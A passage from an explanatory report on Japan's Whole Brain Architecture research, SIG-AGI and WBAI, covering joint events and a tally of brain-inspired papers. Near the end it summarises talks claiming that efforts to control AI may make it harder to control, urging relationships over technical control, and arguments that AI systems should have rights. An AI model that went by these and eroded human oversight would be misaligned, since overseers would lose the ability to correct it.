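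The best working example is a model of the hippocampal formation that Taniguchi, Fukawa and Yamakawa designed using BRA in *Hippocampal formation-inspired probabilistic generative model* (2021). A probabilistic generative model describes how hidden causes, such as a robot's location, produce the observed data. Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University presented a later version at the third workshop. In his slides, *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* (2025), he reported that it located a robot better than conventional models and solved the "kidnapped robot" problem, in which a robot must work out where it is after being moved without warning. The system combined a learned model of the world with a metric map, so it is perhaps the closest anyone has come to the demonstration that Takahashi and colleagues wanted in 2015, although it covers only one brain region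 and one kind of task.

It also shows that the anatomy does not translate directly into software, because brain circuits are full of loops, which this type of model cannot contain. *A Whole Brain Probabilistic Generative Model* (Tadahiro Taniguchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2021) therefore added a step to BRA-driven development. In this step, developers assign some connections to generating data and others to inferring causes, and turn the remaining loops into links from one moment to the next.

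There is no integrated software for the whole brain yet, so work on the final milestone, which needs it, can hardly have started. Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on the Brain-Morphic Software Implementation and Testing System (BITS)*, conceded that the WBA approach "struggles with building large-scale brain-inspired systems". They proposed a framework to guide developers from design to testing, in which each circuit can be either a detailed model with spiking neurons or a more abstract neural network.

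### Was it the quickest route?

In 2014 the seminar's organisers thought that copying the whole brain was the quickest way to AGI. Takahashi and colleagues wrote the next year that they aimed to complete AGI in Japan ahead of others. In 2021 Yamakawa still argued for the approach on grounds of speed. Learning mechanisms can be combined in a huge number of ways, he reasoned, and searching through them by machine would take more computing power than anyone could get for the time being. The brain is a general intelligence that already works, so it is sensible to look at designs that resemble it.

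The argument is reasonable, but later developments have counted against it. The general-purpose models of 2026 are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, and their developers did not base the designs on brain anatomy. These models are far more general than any software the WBA approach has produced, even by SIG-AGI's own definition of AGI. Their developers largely avoided the search that worried Yamakawa by scaling up a few fairly uniform designs and letting training produce the specialised parts.

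Neuroscience also provides some evidence that building AGI may not require data on brain anatomy. Japan's state-funded "digital brain" project originally defined its goal as a mathematical model that integrates anatomical and physiological data. The project's leader, Shigeo Okabe of RIKEN, called for a more flexible definition in *中核拠点におけるデジタル脳研究の今後の在り方について* (2026), a set of slides for a government committee. One of his reasons was that models can help to predict brain function without being based on such data. Predicting brain function is not the same as building AGI, but if models can help with the first without anatomical data, it is harder to argue that engineers need that data for the second.

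### Would it be easier to understand and live with?

By 2024 the case for WBA had a different emphasis. Yamakawa (2024), in *[Call for Participants] 1st International Whole Brain Architecture Workshop*, wrote that AI with an architecture like the human brain's has "intrinsic high interpretability and human compatibility". He still sought AGI and thought these qualities could help to reach it. He had already touched on compatibility in 2021, when he considered the approach's greatest use to be AI that people find familiar when they communicate with it.

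This argument does not depend on reaching AGI first, so the success of other models does not refute it. Those models even strengthen it somewhat, because the internal structure of predictive models is increasingly hard to access, as Okabe's slides also mention. In a program built from a BRA, every component has a stated function and a known counterpart in the brain, so an engineer who sees the program misjudge a reward knows which components to check.

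But "intrinsic" is too strong, because the labels on the components are hypotheses, and a component that learns may stop performing the function it is labelled with. Taniguchi wants to update the modules with deep generative models and transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A labelled diagram is less informative if each box contains a network that nobody understands. The brain is also a poor model of transparency. Most neural activity is hard to interpret, which is why SCID exists.

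Compatibility with people is even less certain. An AI that reasons somewhat as people do might be easier to predict, but people have the same brain architecture and still deceive and fight one another. Yamakawa himself expected that brain-inspired AI might behave problematically, and suggested that research on human cognitive impairment could help. He, Taniguchi and Takeshi Nakashima organised a session at ICONIP called "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI". One of its three papers was on interpretable anomaly detection in a hippocampus-inspired model, which is relevant to a small part of the problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether a WBA system is easier to understand or safer than an ordinary one of similar ability, and such a test would be hard to do until WBA systems are more capable.

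The proponents have responded to the newer models. Yamakawa and colleagues granted that recent AI performs remarkably well, but said that modelling the human brain "remains a crucial challenge". That is true, but this is a narrower goal than the 2015 one. Taniguchi objected that general models for robots need a lot of data and computing power, and that there are still limits to doing everything with a single model. He also thought an AI needs a body to develop human cognitive functions. His point about data and computing power is fair, but it is a weak reason to expect WBA to overtake models that already work.

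He also responded by asking whether language models correspond only to the brain's language areas, whether they could be made more like a human brain, and how to map them onto a BRA. His plan for future robots includes language models and other large pretrained models alongside the brain-inspired modules. That may be the approach's best chance of a practical role, but much of the robots' intelligence would then come from networks whose design isn't based on the brain.

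## What have the two bodies done together, and how much of SIG-AGI's programme is brain-inspired?

SIG-AGI and WBAI have run almost nothing together. No announcement seems to name both as co-hosts (共催), but people from each have often taken part in the other's events, and WBAI members have presented some of their work at SIG-AGI. In a sample of seven SIG-AGI meetings, about a fifth of the papers were brain-inspired, and most of those came from people outside WBAI.

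### Joint events

SIG-AGI and WBAI came closest to a joint project in 2015, with a plan for an open AGI research body. After SIG-AGI's founding symposium that September, researchers from several groups, including WBAI and Goertzel's open-source project OpenCog, discussed working together, but OpenAI's launch in December seems to have ended the plan.

In *AGI in Japan, 2016*, Arakawa wrote that "people in WBAI and SIG-AGI" took part, so it is unclear whether either body had formally agreed to anything. Their officers overlapped so much that he may have meant the same few people.

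In October 2016 WBAI held a three-day hackathon at Keio University. It gave entrants a simple brain-inspired cognitive architecture, connected to a virtual world in a game engine, and let them build whatever they liked with it. According to WBAI's announcement, which Hatena Bookmark reproduces, JSAI linked the hackathon to its own anniversary programme because it saw value in developing AGI openly. The formal tie was between WBAI and JSAI, SIG-AGI's parent society. Yamakawa may well have arranged it, but there is no sign that SIG-AGI was a host. SIG-AGI held its own event for JSAI's thirtieth anniversary that year.

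WBAI has co-hosts for some events. A listing for a March 2019 WBA seminar, game-creators.jp's *第26回 WBA勉強会* (2019), names a government ministry's research project as co-host. So the lack of notices naming SIG-AGI as a co-host probably means the two rarely or never hosted events together.

### Events with people from both

WBAI ran two sessions on whole brain architecture at ICONIP 2016 in Kyoto. Yamakawa chaired them with Takashi Omori of Tamagawa University. Ichise, then SIG-AGI's chief secretary, co-wrote one of the ten talks in the APNNS programme, on how neural language models represent relations. The talk's title has no obvious connection with the brain, so WBAI seems to have interpreted the sessions' subject loosely. Most of the other talks were closer to that subject. Arakawa introduced WBAI, Kotone Itaya and colleagues presented BriCA, and Ichisugi spoke about a type of Bayesian network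 he was developing.

JSAI's annual convention has been a more regular meeting place. SIG-AGI held sessions there in 2016 and 2017, and in 2017 it also arranged an informal meeting with Marcus Hutter, according to *AGI in Japan, 2017*. Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi spoke in the same session at the 2018 convention, where Yamakawa gave his affiliations as Dwango and WBAI. The 2020 convention had sessions on world models, the internal models that an AI can use to predict its environment.

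JSAI's *OS-12* (2025) lists four organisers for a session at the May 2025 convention: Yamakawa, Satoshi Kurihara of Keio University, Akira Taniguchi of Ritsumeikan University and Kazuki Miyazawa of Osaka University. Yamakawa gave only his University of Tokyo affiliation, and the other three are not on SIG-AGI's published lists of officers. The session included the brain-like AGI design by Ichisugi and colleagues. Yamakawa and Koichi Takahashi were responsible for another session that year, "Toward Hopeful Futures: AGI Safety and Alignment", which appears in JSAI's *Artificial Intelligence Vol. 40 No. 6* (2025).

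The June 2026 convention does not seem to have had a session devoted to AGI. Rzepka, by then SIG-AGI's chief secretary, co-authored "An AGI Architecture with Hemispheric Integration of Monad-Modules", which was in a general session, *Fundamental AI, theory algorithm* (2026). Its lead author, Masaru Hirakata of the National Maritime Research Institute, had spoken at SIG-AGI in 2019 about what AGI could do for shipbuilding.

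The two organisations also share some speakers who hold no office in either. Hiroshi Nakagawa proposed WBAI's March 2020 seminar on the end of evolution. Eleven months later, at SIG-AGI's seventeenth meeting, he and Kurihara led the questions after a talk on risk analysis by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. SIG-AGI listed five talks for that meeting, none by a speaker from WBAI.

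In November 2022, SIG-AGI's twenty-second meeting included a workshop and panel on a "third wave" of AGI research. Ichisugi argued in his position talk that making existing deep learning models larger could never give them human-like intelligence. He thought models such as GPT-3 and DALL-E were beginning to do some of what the cerebral cortex does, but lacked counterparts to the prefrontal cortex, which controls thought and action, and the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in emotion and motivation. He expected the key to be the brain's parallel loops for learning from reward, which connect these areas to the basal ganglia.

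OpenAI released ChatGPT eight days later. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason and carry out long tasks. This supports Ichisugi's point about learning from reward, but the developers did not need to model the prefrontal cortex.

The panel at the twenty-eighth meeting, in December 2024, was about AI scientists, systems that do research themselves. Rzepka organised the meeting at Keio University and described it in a blog post, *SIG-AGI-28 @ SIGAIs 2024* (2024). He was on the panel with Yachima Kagurazaka and the invited speaker, Shiro Takagi, and Yamakawa moderated. Rzepka called Yamakawa "the group leader", and there is no reason to think Yamakawa was representing WBAI.

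### WBAI's work at SIG-AGI

A talk at SIG-AGI's first ordinary meeting, in December 2015, was about WBAI's software, BriCA. It covered the software's requirements, how much of it was working and what remained to be done. In August 2019 Arakawa and Keita Yanome explained the Animal-AI Olympics, for which WBAI was offering a prize, and discussed how its tasks related to AGI.

The largest contribution was the roadmap for completing a whole brain architecture, which Yamakawa and six co-authors presented at the twenty-fifth meeting, in November 2023. The programme, JSAI's *合同研究会2023* (2023), lists six of the seven under WBAI (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji, Fukawa, Arakawa, Koichi Takahashi and Matsuo) and the seventh, Yuta Ashihara, only under the University of Tokyo. This confirms that Matsuo belonged to WBAI by 2023, but not that he helped to found it.

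The roadmap had many authors but only a fifteen-minute slot. Yamakawa had another fifteen minutes that morning for a talk on how relations between people and a superintelligence might develop, and he co-wrote a half-hour talk on the growing autonomy of American military technology. Those two talks had three times as much time as the roadmap, so whole brain architecture could have seemed like one of his minor interests.

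Arakawa presented a smaller brain-inspired project in March 2024, an agent that moves its eyes and a cursor around a screen of shapes. He based its architecture on the brain's structure and gave it separate central and peripheral vision, as people have.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative (WBAI) began holding its own international workshops that July. None of the 24 papers from the three later SIG-AGI meetings in the sample below is recognisably about BRA. WBAI's technical work has probably moved to its own workshops, which suit it better because their audience already knows what a BRA is. The work has also appeared elsewhere within JSAI, including in an article by Yamakawa and Tawatsuji on "brain-morphic" AGI in the society's journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, Vol. 41 No. 2 (2026).

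### How many papers are brain-inspired?

The table below covers seven meetings between 2017 and 2026 and includes invited talks. A paper has a "WBAI author" if at least one of its authors is among the six people listed under WBAI in the 2023 programme, whatever affiliation they gave at the time. This may overcount WBAI papers, since some of the six may have joined WBAI after writing theirs.

A paper is "brain-inspired" if its title or abstract presents a model of the brain or an AI design based on one. Papers on networks of spiking neurons, which imitate the pulses of real neurons, count. So does every paper by Ichisugi's team at AIST and its partners, because his stated long-term aim is to build AGI by learning from the architecture of the whole brain.

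| Meeting | Date | Papers | With a WBAI author | Brain-inspired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7th | November 2017 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 12th | August 2019 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| 25th | November 2023 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 26th | March 2024 | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| 28th | December 2024 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| 31st | December 2025 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 32nd | March 2026 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | | 61 | 10 | 13 |

The figures for the twenty-fifth and thirty-second meetings come from their programmes. The others come from JSAI's contents lists: *The 7th SIG-AGI* (2017), *The 12th SIG-AGI* (2019), *The 26th SIG-AGI* (2024), *The 28th SIG-AGI* (2024) and *The 31st SIG-AGI* (2025). The English list for 2017 gives no authors for two papers and no abstract for one, so the counts of zero for that year could be too low.

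Thirteen of the 61 papers (21%) are brain-inspired. Three more are borderline: a 2017 paper that connects sequences of actions with activity in a neural network, a 2024 theory of consciousness, and a 2025 paper by Arakawa in which an agent's vision, but not its whole design, imitates a person's. Including them would raise the share to 26%. The first meeting, which is not in the table, had a similar mix, with three of ten abstracts drawing on the brain: one on BriCA, one on attention in neural networks, and one that used the cerebellum to explain why people can find a humanlike agent's smile unpleasant.

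The percentages are rough because they come from only these seven of the 32 meetings SIG-AGI had held by March 2026. But brain-inspired work would make up most of the group's programme only if it were far more common at the other 25.

The two right-hand columns overlap surprisingly little. Only three papers are in both: the roadmap, Arakawa's eye-movement agent, and a 2019 paper in which Tawatsuji and Tatsunori Matsui proposed a way to organise knowledge about the neural circuits for eye movement and face recognition. People outside WBAI wrote the other ten brain-inspired papers, and Ichisugi's team wrote five of those. (The team includes Naoto Takahashi of AIST, who should not be confused with WBAI's Koichi Takahashi.)

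Ichisugi is the hardest person to classify. He helped start the WBA seminar and still chaired the programme committee for its thirty-seventh session, as his slides show, but the SIG-AGI programmes list him under AIST. Counting him under WBAI would raise its total from ten papers to fifteen. That would be reasonable in a history of the WBA movement, but it would exaggerate the organisation's role.

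The remaining brain-inspired papers have little to do with WBAI's method. Norio Emura has presented several versions of his "artificial brain". A group including researchers from NTT tried to get a spiking network to learn the concept of number from sights and sounds, and reported in 2024 that they had not finished the experiment but had found some hints. In March 2026, NTT researchers reported on how the wiring of such a network affects the irregularity of its firing.

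### The rest of the programme

Yamakawa has mostly used SIG-AGI to discuss superintelligence and risk. He wrote or co-wrote six papers in the sample, and only the roadmap was about whole brain architecture. In a March 2024 paper, he asked whether a superintelligence might come to care about all sentient beings. He acknowledged the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goal, but suggested two ways altruism might still develop. A superintelligence might need it to survive in a society, or might arrive at it by exploring values for itself. He called this "a realistic and promising prospect", which seems optimistic given that he had only shown some ways it could happen.

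He was gloomier in December 2025, when he described a "Boomerang Paradox" in which attempts to control AI may make it harder to control. He suggested that the difficulty starts to rise disproportionately once AI becomes more than 2.0 to 2.5 times as capable as people, and recommended putting more effort into building relationships with AI than into technical control. The paradox deserves discussion, but the numbers are best treated as guesses, because he based them on only three to five historical cases and called them provisional.

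Law is another regular subject, largely because of Yoshinori Okamoto of the law and patent firm Yuasa and Hara, who presented at five of the seven meetings, as often as Ichisugi's team. He has argued that AI systems should have rights, proposed ways to certify AGI, and drafted an "AI constitution". In 2025 he suggested that certified AGIs could be given rights in order to stop uncertified AIs from being misused.

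The 2017 papers were mainly about reinforcement learning and other machine learning, including experiments with a real robot. By December 2024, most concerned language models or other generative AI. Daiki Shirafuji and colleagues, for instance, trained a model on biased text, worked out how its weights had changed, and subtracted that change from the original model to reduce its social biases. Rzepka and Kei Okada tested whether language models could estimate what people would perceive in a described scene, and found that the models did poorly on Japanese sentences until they were given extra training.

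Some work on general intelligence has drawn on neither language models nor the brain. At a 2018 meeting, Susumu Katayama discussed a computable variant of Hutter's AIXI, which no computer could run in its original form. His working version had won an award in a 2017 competition. The 2018 meetings also covered symbol emergence in robotics, in which robots develop categories and words from their own experience. Tomoaki Nakamura and colleagues had shown that a robot could learn part of a human language by combining input from several senses.

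An economics paper at the first meeting argued for a basic income if AGI replaced human labour. Economics came up again ten years later, in December 2025, when Tomohiro Inoue argued that countries relying on imported AGI might stagnate or decline, and that Japan therefore needed its own.

That December meeting had an audience of 177, the largest of any group at JSAI's joint conference, according to JSAI's figures. SIG-AGI's meetings in August 2025 and March 2026 had 34 each. Most of the difference is probably because the joint conference brought together people from many groups.

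SIG-AGI's March 2026 programme lists seven talks and no speaker from WBAI. The invited speaker, Roy Siegelmann of MIT, discussed a problem in aligning language models, which is that people may refuse to use a model that ignores social norms, but one that follows prevailing opinion too closely can spread misinformation. SIG-AGI seems not to have published a programme for a thirty-third meeting by early December 2026.
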